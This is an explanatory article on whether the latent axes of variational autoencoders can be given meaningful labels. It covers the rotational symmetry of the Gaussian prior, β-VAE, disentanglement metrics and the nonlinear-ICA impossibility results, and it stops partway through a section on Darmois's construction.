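# Rotational symmetry of the Gaussian prior and whether variational autoencoder latent axes can be labelled as units

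## What is a latent axis, and what does it mean to label one as a unit?

A variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced by Kingma and Welling (2013) in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, is a pair of neural networks. One compresses each item in a dataset, usually an image, into a short list of numbers, and the other rebuilds the item from that list. The list is the latent code, written $z$, and each of its coordinates is a latent axis. Researchers often name the axes of a trained VAE, for example "head angle" or "hair length". Naming an axis this way treats it as a unit, meaning a single scalar or channel that a network computes and that a person can describe on its own. Whether the names are warranted depends on what, if anything, makes a VAE use one set of axes rather than another.

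### The model and its loss

The encoder takes an image $x$ and outputs a probability distribution over codes, the approximate posterior $q(z|x)$, rather than a single code. The decoder takes a code $z$ and outputs a distribution $p(x|z)$ over images, whose mean serves as the reconstruction. The prior $p(z)$ is the distribution assumed for codes before any image is given. Kingma and Welling chose the standard Gaussian $N(0, I)$, in which the coordinates are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. To generate a new image, one draws a code from the prior and decodes it.

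Ideally, training would maximise $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model gives to the data. That requires an integral over all possible codes, which nobody can compute when the decoder is a neural network. Kingma and Welling therefore used the identity

$$\log p(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big) + \mathrm{ELBO}(x).$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another; it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two coincide. The remaining term, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), can thus never exceed $\log p(x)$. It reaches $\log p(x)$ when the approximate posterior equals the true one, $p(z|x)$. Written out, it is

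$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards good reconstruction. If the decoder outputs a Gaussian whose mean is an image $g(z)$ and whose variance $\tau^2$ is fixed, this term is the negative squared error divided by $2\tau^2$, plus a constant. The second term penalises posteriors that differ from the prior.

Kingma and Welling made this computable by having the encoder output two numbers for each latent axis, a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The approximate posterior is then a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix, so the noise on one axis is independent of the noise on every other. They described the diagonal form as a simplifying choice, not a limitation of the method. It is still the standard form in textbooks such as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). It also influences which axes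 a trained VAE uses.

During training the program draws noise $\varepsilon$ from $N(0, I)$ and sets $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\varepsilon_j$, so that gradients can pass through the sampling step to the encoder. One draw per image was enough in the original experiments, which used batches of 100 images. The KL term needs no sampling, because for two Gaussians it has a closed form, which Muñoz and Ramele (2026), in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*, derive step by step from the one-dimensional case. For a Gaussian decoder, the loss that the program minimises is, up to constants,

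$$\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\,\|x - g(z)\|^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j}\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log\sigma_j^2 - 1\big).$$

The penalty is a sum with one term per axis. An axis with $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ for every input adds nothing to the penalty. Such an axis is passive: its value is pure prior noise, so it carries no information about the input. An axis that places an image at $\mu_j = 1$ with a precise $\sigma_j = 0.1$ adds about 2.3 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Training tends to keep an axis active only where the precision improves reconstruction by more than it adds to the penalty.

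### What β changes

In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) multiplied the KL term by a constant β. They started from the problem of reconstructing the data as well as possible while keeping the KL divergence below a fixed limit, and β is the multiplier that enforces the limit. With β = 1, this is the ordinary VAE. They hypothesised that β > 1 would favour codes in which separate axes hold separate properties of the data, because the prior's coordinates are independent. They used β = 5 for images of chairs, 20 for synthetic 3D faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities.

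In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) explain the effect in terms of capacity. Each latent axis acts as a noisy channel, and the average KL divergence is an upper bound on the information the channels can carry per image. A larger β penalizes that information more heavily, so the model transmits less of it and the reconstructions lose fine detail. In a small demonstration, they trained two models on pictures of a single blurred spot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The VAE with β = 1 spread the two positions over four latent axes, while the model with β = 150 used two.

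### Latent traversals

Most names for latent axes come from traversals. In a traversal, as Burgess and colleagues describe it, the encoder first converts a seed image to a code. The researcher then changes one coordinate in steps from −3 to 3, holds the rest at their inferred values, decodes each altered code and prints the images in a row. Under the standard Gaussian prior, about 99.7% of a coordinate's values fall between −3 and 3, so the row should cover nearly the full range of the axis.

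One such row, from the β-VAE trained on celebrity photographs, shows a face turning steadily from one side to the other while little else changes. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) reprints a similar row as its opening example of an axis that isolates a single property. "Head angle" is a natural label for the axis because the change is continuous, has an everyday name, and was produced by changing only one number.

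Other rows are harder to name. In the ordinary VAE that Higgins and colleagues trained for comparison, head angle changed together with expression, glasses and gender. Even in their β-VAE, one axis ran from an elderly man to a younger woman, so "age" and "gender" would each describe only part of the change.

A clean row is evidence that the decoder responds to the axis in the way the name suggests, at least near the seed images. It is weaker evidence for the name than it looks, because another axis might also turn the head, and a slanted direction, one that changes several coordinates at once, might give a row just as clean. People seldom print traversals along slanted directions.

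### Unit-level concept dissection

Traversals rely on a person judging images by eye. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) defined a more systematic way to name units in image classifiers. A unit there is one channel of a convolutional layer. For each image, it produces an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers that records how strongly the channel responds in each region.

1. Assemble images in which people have marked concepts. The authors merged several existing collections into one called Broden, which has 1,197 concepts by the count of Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. The concepts range from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, and most of the markings go down to the pixel.
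2. Run every image through the network and record the activation map of each unit $k$.
3. Find the threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions across the dataset.
4. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the annotations and keep the regions where it reaches $T_k$. This gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for each image.
5. Compare the mask with the region $L_c(x)$ that people marked for concept $c$, by intersection over union (IoU):

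$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

6. Accept $c$ as a label for the unit if the score is above 0.04. Where several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest score.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, raters had found 194 of the 256 units interpretable. For those units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels as good descriptions, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. A unit that responds to a recognisable concept missing from Broden also scores badly, because the method can find only concepts in its vocabulary.

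Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls the 0.04 threshold "surprisingly low" and objects that the original paper gives no reason for it. He points out that even the best example units in that paper reach an IoU of only 30%, and that in one network up to 37 different units match "airplane". Bau and colleagues had already partly addressed this criticism by reporting that other thresholds change the number of labelled units but leave the ranking of networks stable. This supports comparisons between networks but does little to justify the label on any particular unit.

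A threshold of 0.04 is lax when a unit's mask and a concept cover equally large areas, because an overlap of less than 8% of either area is enough to pass. The threshold is stricter for larger concepts, because a mask that covers 0.5% of positions can never fill them. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels, no unit can score above about 0.10 on it, and a score of 0.04 requires roughly 42% of the unit's mask to fall on the concept, compared with 5% by chance. A passing score therefore usually indicates a real association. But the procedure picks the best of more than a thousand concepts for each unit, which makes accidental matches more likely, and even a real association can be far too loose to justify naming the unit after the concept.

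Freiesleben has another objection, which seems more serious. He argues that part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active when the concept is present and if removing or altering it disrupts the network's use of the concept. Overlap scores test only the first condition. He reports that when the same research group later removed individual units from classifiers, accuracy on the affected class fell by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

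Network Dissection can't be applied directly to a latent axis, because an axis has one value per image and no activation map to compare with annotated regions. The general idea still applies, since one can compare the axis's value with annotations of whole images or intervene on it, as a traversal does. Channels inside a convolutional decoder do have activation maps, so the original procedure works on them with little change.

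### The assumption behind a label

When we label an axis this way, we assume that the coordinate axes are special. Suppose a VAE has one axis for head angle and another for hair length. We can replace them with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, and adjust the decoder to undo the mixing. The new code holds the same information and produces the same faces, but each new axis changes both head angle and hair length, so neither name fits. Labelling an axis "head angle" therefore means claiming that this particular axis represents head angle, as well as that the code contains it somewhere.

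Zhou and colleagues describe two possibilities for classifiers. Interpretable concepts might appear along most directions in the space that a layer's units span, in which case labelling a single unit would be no more meaningful than labelling a random mixture of units. Or training might converge to a special set of axes, each aligned with something a person would recognise. Experiments that rotated a classifier's units favoured the second possibility, but a VAE has a different objective, so the question must be tested separately for VAEs.

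### Disentanglement and its scores

The VAE literature usually calls the property of having special axes disentanglement. A generative factor is a variable that produced the data, such as an object's size or position, and a code is disentangled when each latent axis responds to one factor and hardly to the others. Visual inspection was still the standard test when Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed numerical scores in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. Two scores recur below. Both are computed by building a table that relates every factor to every latent axis and then reducing it to one number, as *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) describes.

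Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). Mutual information $I(z_j; v_k)$ measures how much the value of axis $j$ reveals about factor $k$, and the entropy $H(v_k)$ is the most there is to reveal. With $K$ known factors,

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j^{(k)}}; v_k) - \max_{j \neq j^{(k)}} I(z_j; v_k)\Big),$$

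where $j^{(k)}$ is the axis that reveals most about factor $k$. The score lies between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues subtract the runner-up so that the score falls when the axes rotate away from the factors, which they say the earlier score of Higgins and colleagues could not detect. In the example of head angle and hair length, the sum and the difference reveal equally much about each factor if both factors follow the same symmetric distribution, and the gap drops to zero.

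DCI, the framework of Eastwood and Williams, stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. One trains a simple predictor of each factor from the latent code and records how important each axis was to the prediction. If $P_{jk}$ is the share of axis $j$'s total importance that goes to factor $k$, the disentanglement score of the axis is

$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} P_{jk}\log_K P_{jk}.$$

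An axis's disentanglement score is 1 if it helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. The overall score is the average across axes, weighted by their importance. Completeness measures whether a single axis suffices to predict each factor, and informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are. A single number labelled "DCI" is usually the disentanglement score.

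For labelling, the disentanglement part of DCI is arguably more relevant than MIG. MIG computes its gap separately for each factor, so it does not directly penalise an axis that is the most informative one for two factors. A one-word label could not accurately describe such an axis.

Both scores need the true factors, which is why so much of the evidence comes from artificial images:

- dSprites consists of white two-dimensional shapes on a black background, with three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions in each direction.
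- Shapes3D consists of rendered scenes of a single solid object in a room, which vary in the colours of floor, wall and object and in the object's size, shape and orientation.
- CelebA consists of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with yes-or-no annotations such as "eyeglasses" or "smiling", but without a record of the factors that produced the photographs.

On CelebA, then, a name such as "head angle" rests mostly on traversals.

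### Principal components analysis

Researchers usually compare a VAE's axes with those of principal components analysis (PCA), a much older compression method. PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix. If no two of the variances are equal, the data determine each direction up to its sign.

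PCA's axes are thus special in a precise sense, but they need not be ones that anyone would name. Higgins and colleagues make this point when they distinguish independent codes from disentangled ones. They note that PCA projects data onto independent components, which generally do not line up with the generative factors. For example, the direction of greatest variance in a set of face photographs might well combine lighting with background colour.

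## Why does a Gaussian prior leave the latent axes undetermined?

Replacing head angle and hair length with their sum and difference is a rotation of the latent space. Under the standard Gaussian prior, any rotation turns a trained VAE into another VAE that fits the data exactly as well. The data therefore give no reason to prefer one set of axes to a rotated set, however many images there are. The proof shows where this argument stops applying to the VAEs that people train in practice.

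### The rotated model

With $d$ latent axes, the density of $N(0, I)$ is

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|z\|^2\big).$$

The density of the Gaussian prior $N(0, I)$ depends on $z$ only through $\|z\|$, the distance from the origin. Here, a rotation is any matrix $U$ with $U^\top U = I$, which includes reflections. Rotations preserve lengths and volumes, so if $z$ follows $N(0, I)$, then $Uz$ does too.

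Suppose a trained VAE has decoder $\mathrm{Dec}(z)$, and a second model has code $Uz$ and decoder $\mathrm{Dec}(U^\top z)$. The second decoder undoes the rotation and then applies the first decoder, so it produces the same images. It need not be any larger. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) points out that the first layer of the network can absorb the rotation. If that layer computes $Wz + b$, replacing the weights $W$ with $WU^\top$ is enough.

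The probability that the second model gives to an image $x$ is

$$p_U(x) = \int p(z)\,p(x|U^\top z)\,dz = \int p(Uz)\,p(x|z)\,dz = \int p(z)\,p(x|z)\,dz = p(x).$$

The second expression comes from substituting $Uz$ for $z$, and the third from the symmetry of the prior. Rolínek and colleagues state as a proposition that if the prior is rotationally symmetric, the log-likelihood does not depend on $U$. They don't claim the result is new, but they knew of no earlier formal statement of it.

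### The ELBO and the β-VAE objective

A VAE maximises the ELBO, not the likelihood itself, so the encoder matters as well. If the original encoder outputs a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$, the rotated encoder has to output one with mean $U\mu$ and covariance $USU^\top$. The reconstruction term stays the same, because the decoder undoes the rotation of every sampled code. The KL term for a Gaussian with any covariance matrix is

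$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|\mu\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,S - \log\det S - d\big),$$

and a rotation changes neither the length of $\mu$ nor the trace or determinant of $S$. The ELBO therefore has the same value for both models, which is the second proposition of Rolínek and colleagues.

This is useful in practice only if the encoder can output the rotated posterior. An encoder that outputs a full covariance matrix always can, but one that outputs a diagonal covariance matrix usually can't, because the rotated covariance $USU^\top$ is generally not diagonal. Rolínek and colleagues point out that this is why the loss in ordinary VAE code is not invariant to rotation.

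In *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) prove that the β-VAE objective, with a Gaussian encoder and a Gaussian prior of equal variances, has the same value for every rotation of the latent space, whatever β is. Rotation changes neither of the objective's two terms, so their relative weight is irrelevant. This undercuts the hypothesis of Higgins and colleagues that a larger β favours separate factors because the prior's coordinates are independent. Under $N(0, I)$, the coordinates along any set of perpendicular directions are independent, including directions that mix the factors.

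Mathieu and colleagues also work out what β does change. If one rescales the code by $\sqrt{\beta}$ and adjusts the networks to match, the β-VAE objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta(x) = \mathrm{ELBO}(x) + \frac{\beta - 1}{2}\log\det S(x) + \text{constant},$$

where the right-hand side refers to the rescaled model. A β above 1 thus amounts to a reward for noisier posteriors, which makes the codes of different images overlap more. Since the determinant is the same after any rotation, the reward has no direct bearing on which directions serve as axes. The authors accept that β can have an indirect effect when the posterior is diagonal, by strengthening whatever preference the diagonal form already introduces.

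### Azimuth, skin brightness and hair length

Rolínek and colleagues illustrate the problem with three factors of a face: azimuth $a$ (the head angle), skin brightness $s$ and hair length $h$. They start from an ideal code $(a, s, h)$ with one factor on each axis and multiply it by the rotation matrix

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 & 0.61 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & -0.61 \\ -0.61 & 0.61 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

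Each row lists how much azimuth, skin brightness and hair length contribute to one of the new coordinates.

This is a 60° rotation about the line halfway between the first two axes. A face with $a = 1$ and $s = h = 0$ gets the new code $(0.75, 0.25, -0.61)$. The rotated decoder maps this code back to $(1, 0, 0)$ and produces the same face, so reconstruction is just as good.

Traversals, however, look different. A step of 1 along the new first axis, with the other two fixed, changes azimuth by 0.75, skin brightness by 0.25 and hair length by 0.61. The row of images would show a head that turns while its hair grows and its skin becomes somewhat brighter. If the original factors are independent and have equal variances, azimuth accounts for 56% of this axis's variance and hair length for 38%, so "azimuth" might just pass as a rough label. The new third axis has no plausible name, since azimuth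 and skin brightness each account for three eighths of its variance and hair length for the remaining quarter.

If the original factors follow $N(0, I)$, the new coordinates do too, so nobody could detect the mixing by checking whether the axes are independent or whether the codes match the prior.

### What survives a rotation

A rotation of the latent space preserves the distance between any two codes and the angle between any two directions. It also preserves which images the decoder can make and how probable each one is.

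Rotation does not preserve the identity of the axes. For any direction in the latent space, some rotation makes that direction axis 1. A rotation in $d$ dimensions has $d(d-1)/2$ free angles, which is 3 for the example above and 496 for the 32-axis model that Rolínek and colleagues trained on CelebA. Signed permutations are harmless exceptions because they only reorder the axes and flip their signs. The label "azimuth" would still be correct if it moved from axis 1 to axis 7 and ran from right to left instead of left to right.

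Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, treat anything computed from the latent codes as a task, and call the task identifiable if its result is the same for all models that give the data the same distribution. By this standard, naming axis 1 is not an identifiable task when the models differ by rotations, but naming a direction can be. Suppose someone subtracts the average code of faces without glasses from the average code of faces with them, and calls the result the "glasses" direction. In a rotated model, the same calculation gives the rotated direction, and moving along it changes the decoded images in exactly the same way. The symmetry is therefore an objection to labelling axes, but not to the idea that a VAE's latent space contains meaningful directions.

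In practice, distances are less reliable than this suggests, because retraining a flexible model can change more than the rotation. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, trained two models from scratch on the same data about gene activity in cells. The models produced similar clusters, but the distances between clusters differed considerably, so neither latent space was a rotated copy of the other. Rotation is the only ambiguity in probabilistic PCA, whose decoder is linear, but a nonlinear decoder can also compensate for nonlinear distortions of the latent space.

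Syrota and colleagues address this by measuring distances through the decoder. They define the distance between two codes as the smallest length, in data space, of any decoded path between them. They prove that two models with the same data distribution agree on these distances, and on angles and volumes measured in the same way. The proof requires, among other things, that the decoder never maps two codes to the same output. A VAE need not meet that condition, though they report that the method worked on VAEs in their experiments. They add that the domain experts they know rarely assign meaning to the coordinates. Losing the axes matters little to such users, but reliable distances do not help someone who wants to label axes.

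### Would unequal variances help?

An obvious response is to choose a prior that is not the same in every direction. The simplest candidate is $N(0, D)$, a Gaussian whose coordinates are independent but have different variances, listed in the diagonal matrix $D$. Its contours are ellipsoids instead of spheres. An ordinary rotation $U$ turns the covariance $D$ into $UDU^\top$. If all the variances differ, this equals $D$ only when $U$ just flips the signs of coordinates, so the prior is no longer rotationally symmetric in the strict sense.

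Xi and Bloem-Reddy show why that isn't enough. In their framework, a transformation of the latent space is undetectable if it maps an allowed prior to an allowed prior and the class of decoders can absorb it. They use this to explain an old puzzle about linear models. With a prior fixed at $N(0, I)$, rotations are undetectable but changes of scale are not, because stretching an axis alters the prior. For $N(0, D)$, we therefore need to ask which transformations preserve it, and these need not be rotations.

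Consider

$$A = D^{1/2}\,U\,D^{-1/2}.$$

Reading from the right, this matrix rescales every axis to variance 1, applies a rotation, and scales the axes back. If $z$ has covariance $D$, the covariance of $Az$ is

$$A D A^\top = D^{1/2} U D^{-1/2}\, D\, D^{-1/2} U^\top D^{1/2} = D^{1/2} U U^\top D^{1/2} = D.$$

So $Az$ has the same distribution as $z$. A decoder that starts by applying $A^{-1}$ gives the data the same likelihood as before, and its first layer can again absorb the extra matrix. There is one such $A$ for every rotation $U$, so the ambiguity is as large as it was under $N(0, I)$.

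For example, if the variances are 4 and 1 and the turn is 45°, the new coordinates are approximately $0.71z_1 - 1.41z_2$ and $0.35z_1 + 0.71z_2$. They are uncorrelated and have variances 4 and 1, as the prior requires, but each gets half its variance from each old axis. Khemakhem and colleagues extend the argument to every prior with independent coordinates, including non-Gaussian ones, provided the decoder may be nonlinear.

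### Where the posterior comes in

Unequal prior variances therefore don't improve the likelihood, but they might improve the ELBO, because a restricted encoder may be unable to follow the transformation $A$. Mathieu and colleagues give an example in which it can't. Suppose the encoder must add the same amount of noise to every axis, and the prior has one wide axis and one narrow one. The wide axis can hold more information because codes can spread out further on it relative to the noise. If the noise variance is 0.01 and the prior variances are 4 and 1, the wide axis can carry up to about 3.0 nats per image and the narrow one about 2.3. A factor that matters a lot for reconstruction is therefore more likely to end up on the wide axis. Mathieu and colleagues add that this would make the axis less arbitrary, but not a true factor of the data.

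An ordinary diagonal posterior, by contrast, has a separate variance for each axis. Dividing each coordinate by its prior standard deviation therefore converts a model with prior $N(0, D)$ into one with prior $N(0, I)$. The posterior stays diagonal, the KL term is unchanged, and the adjacent encoder and decoder layers absorb the rescaling. The two priors thus have the same solutions up to the scale of each coordinate, and they favour the same alignments, if any.

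| Posterior covariance | Undetected changes under $N(0, I)$ | Undetected changes under $N(0, D)$, all variances different |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All rotations | All matrices $D^{1/2}UD^{-1/2}$ |
| Diagonal, a free variance for each axis | In general, only signed permutations | The same, after rescaling the axes |
| Same variance on every axis | All rotations | Only sign flips |

The table covers linear changes and assumes that the decoder can compensate for them. Unequal variances fix the axes more firmly only in the last row.

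### Experiments with unequal variances

Mathieu and colleagues trained β-VAEs with ten latent axes on dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes, under three Gaussian priors. The first was $N(0, I)$. The second had unequal standard deviations derived from the principal components of the images. The third started with the same standard deviations, but training could adjust them. They trained 100 networks for each setting and scored each network with Kim and Mnih's measure of how well the latent axes line up with the known factors.

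At a given reconstruction loss, the networks with unequal variances scored better on average than those with $N(0, I)$, and the networks with learned variances scored better still. Under $N(0, I)$, raising β did not improve the scores. Scores varied so widely between networks that the result is little help in predicting what any one trained model will look like.

The paper attributes the gain to the broken rotational symmetry, but that explanation seems incomplete. The encoder outputs ten means and ten variances, as in the middle row of the table, so the two kinds of prior have equivalent solutions and their best solutions can't differ in alignment. The gain more likely arises during training. Unequal variances make the axes unequal from the first step, which may steer the optimiser towards better-aligned solutions also available under $N(0, I)$. Training a standard-prior model with suitably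 rescaled starting weights and step sizes would test this.

Jacobsen and Duraisamy (2021) describe individual runs in more detail in *Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders*. They simulated fluid flowing through a porous material. Two numbers determined how permeable the material was at each point, and each data item recorded the resulting pressure and velocity on a 65 × 65 grid. They trained VAEs with two latent axes and diagonal posteriors on up to 512 such items. Training began with a very small β, which kept the latent codes from going unused, and ended with β = 1.

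They first drew the two numbers from $N(0, I)$, so that the prior matched their true distribution. Even then, the results ranged from almost perfect alignment to almost complete mixing. Two runs that differed only in their random starting weights reached losses of about −9.50 and −9.42, but only the first was nearly perfectly disentangled. A user could hardly have guessed from the losses alone that labels were justified for the first run and wrong for the second.

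Jacobsen and Duraisamy then compared the standard prior with a hierarchical one, in which a small extra network learns the shape of the prior during training and adds only 0.048% to the number of parameters. They drew the two physical numbers from a mixture of four Gaussian clusters at the corners of a square, which makes any rotation easy to see. With the standard prior, none of 50 runs was disentangled, and 10% collapsed into models that ignored the latent code. With the learned prior, roughly half of 50 runs were disentangled and none collapsed. The unsuccessful runs were all rotated by about 45°, so that each axis mixed the two numbers equally. Jacobsen and Duraisamy suspect that the KL term has a local minimum at that angle.

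They also plotted the KL term of trained models against the angle of an artificial rotation, with the decoder undoing the rotation each time. The curve was flat for the standard prior, as the theorem requires, but rose and fell for a learned one. They take this as evidence that a learned prior fixes the orientation, but the plot covers only ordinary rotations. If the learned prior is a Gaussian with a different scale on each axis, as they suggest it may be, the KL term would still be flat along the transformations $D^{1/2}UD^{-1/2}$. The improvement over 50 runs is evidence that the learned prior helped, but the curve doesn't establish that it helped by fixing the orientation.

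The benefit also did not carry over to three dimensions. In 20 runs with three physical numbers and a learned prior, 12 models reproduced the clusters but rotated them, and the other 8 did not reproduce their shape. Another 15 runs used a plain Gaussian prior without rotational symmetry, which is nearly a direct test of the proposal to use unequal variances. These models also captured the clusters but got the orientation wrong. Reconstruction was accurate in every case. Jacobsen and Duraisamy note that chance alignment becomes much less likely with more dimensions, because there are more ways to rotate.

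Giving the model the true physical values of a few items did work reliably. Back in two dimensions, a term added to the loss pulled the codes of those items towards their true values. Labels for about 1% of the items, roughly five, were enough to start producing well-aligned axes consistently. With labels for 3% to 8%, separate runs produced nearly identical codes.

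## Do the impossibility theorems rule out labelled axes?

The rotations described so far rely on the symmetry of the Gaussian. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no other prior with independent coordinates fixes the axes either, if the decoder can be any function. A model that fits the data and has independent coordinates therefore has not necessarily found the right axes. The theorem does not rule out labels that rest on something else, such as a restriction on the decoder or information beyond the images.

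### The theorem

Suppose the code $z$ has $d \geq 2$ coordinates and a density of the form

$$p(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p_i(z_i).$$

A prior of this form is called factorised, and its coordinates are independent. The theorem states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$, from the set of possible codes onto itself, with two properties:

- $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, so that $P(f(z) \leq u) = P(z \leq u)$ for every possible code $u$.
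- $\partial f_i(u)/\partial u_j \neq 0$ for all $i$ and $j$ and almost every $u$, so that each new coordinate depends on every old one.

As with a rotation, a second model with code $\hat z = f(z)$ can apply $f^{-1}$ at the start of its decoder and so produce the same images with the same probabilities. If $z$ had head angle and hair length on separate axes, each axis of $\hat z$ would depend on both.

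A training method that receives only images cannot determine which of the two models produced them. The code it returns can't be disentangled with respect to both $z$ and $\hat z$. More images would not help, as the same group stresses in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), because the two models produce the same distribution of images.

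### How to build the transformation

The proof converts any factorised prior into a standard Gaussian, rotates it, and converts it back. Let $F_i$ be the cumulative distribution function of coordinate $i$, so that $F_i(x)$ is the probability that the coordinate is at most $x$, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the one-dimensional standard Gaussian.

1. Replace each coordinate $u_i$ with $F_i(u_i)$, its percentile written as a fraction. The result is uniform between 0 and 1 on every axis.
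2. Apply $\Phi^{-1}$ to each coordinate. The result follows $N(0, I)$.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix $A$ that has no zero entries. The result still follows $N(0, I)$, because that distribution is rotationally symmetric.
4. Apply $\Phi$ to each coordinate, which makes the result uniform again.
5. Apply $F_i^{-1}$ to each coordinate, which restores the original prior.

In one line, with $F$ and $\Phi$ acting on each coordinate separately,

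$$f(u) = F^{-1}\Big(\Phi\big(A\,\Phi^{-1}(F(u))\big)\Big).$$

All the mixing happens in step 3. Locatello and colleagues use the matrix $A = I - 2vv^\top$, where $v$ is a vector of length 1. Its diagonal entries are $1 - 2v_i^2$ and its off-diagonal entries are $-2v_iv_j$ (the paper's appendix omits the factor 2, which does not affect the argument). They set $v_1^2$ to any number between 0 and 0.5 and divide the remaining $1 - v_1^2$ equally among the other squares, which gives infinitely many matrices with no zero entries.

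Under the prior $N(0, I)$, steps 1 and 2 cancel, as do steps 4 and 5, so $f$ is the matrix $A$. Under $N(0, D)$, a Gaussian with unequal variances, the five steps reduce to $D^{1/2}AD^{-1/2}$. The theorem therefore covers both of the Gaussian ambiguities already described and extends them to priors with no rotational symmetry.

### A uniform prior on a square

Take two factors that are uniformly distributed on the unit square, and let $A$ be a turn of 45°. Steps 1 and 5 now change nothing. The point $(0.9, 0.5)$ goes to about $(1.28, 0)$ in step 2, to $(0.91, 0.91)$ after the turn, and to $(0.82, 0.82)$ in step 4. Here are four points worked in the same way:

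| Original code | As Gaussian values | After the turn | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.5) | (−1.28, 0) | (−0.91, −0.91) | (0.18, 0.18) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.50, 0.97) |

The top three rows vary only the first factor, yet both new coordinates change by the same amount. If the first factor were head angle, neither new axis could be labelled head angle. The new codes still fill the unit square evenly, because $f$ stretches some directions and shrinks others while preserving area. Around $(0.9, 0.5)$, for instance, a small step in the first factor changes each new coordinate by about 1.07 times the step. A small step in the second changes each by about 0.47 times the step, but one increases and the other decreases.

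A plain 45° rotation would turn the square into a diamond, which contradicts the assumption that codes are uniform on the square. The function $f$ avoids this by bending the inside of the square while leaving its outline in place. A linear decoder can't undo the bending, but a sufficiently flexible network can. So a non-Gaussian prior rules out other axes only if something also restricts the decoder.

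### Why linear models escape

Statisticians knew about this contrast between linear and nonlinear models long before VAEs, from work on independent component analysis (ICA). ICA is a method for recovering independent sources from recordings that mix them, such as separate voices from several microphones in one room. In the linear version, the recordings are $x = As$, where $s$ holds the sources and $A$ is an unknown invertible matrix. If at most one source is Gaussian, the distribution of $x$ determines the sources up to order, scale and sign.

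Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a short proof for sources with smooth densities. Suppose two sets of sources, $s$ and $y$, both explain the recordings, and the sources in each set are independent with variance 1. Then $y = Ms$ for some matrix $M$, which must be orthogonal because both sets have the identity as their covariance matrix. The log-density of $y$ is a sum of functions of one coordinate each, so its mixed second derivatives are zero. Expressed through $s$, this means that

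$$M\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\lambda_1(s_1), \dots, \lambda_n(s_n)\big)\,M^\top$$

is a diagonal matrix at every point, where $\lambda_i$ is the second derivative of $\log p_i$.

If the sources are not Gaussian, the $\lambda_i$ vary from point to point, and at some point they all differ. The columns of $M$ are then eigenvectors of a diagonal matrix with distinct entries, whose only unit eigenvectors are the coordinate directions and their negatives, so $M$ must be a signed permutation. If the sources are Gaussian, every $\lambda_i$ equals −1 everywhere. The product is then $-I$ for any orthogonal $M$, so the sources could be rotated by any angle.

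This short proof doesn't cover the uniform distribution, which isn't smooth at its edges, but the older and more general Darmois–Skitovich theorem does. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) traces the linear case to this theorem. By this theorem, two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. In a plot of recordings from two uniform sources, rescaled to remove correlations, the points fill a tilted square whose edges point along the true axes.

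### Darmois's construction

None of this carries over to nonlinear mixtures. In 1952, Darmois showed how to turn any two variables into independent ones. Keep $x_1$ and replace $x_2$ with

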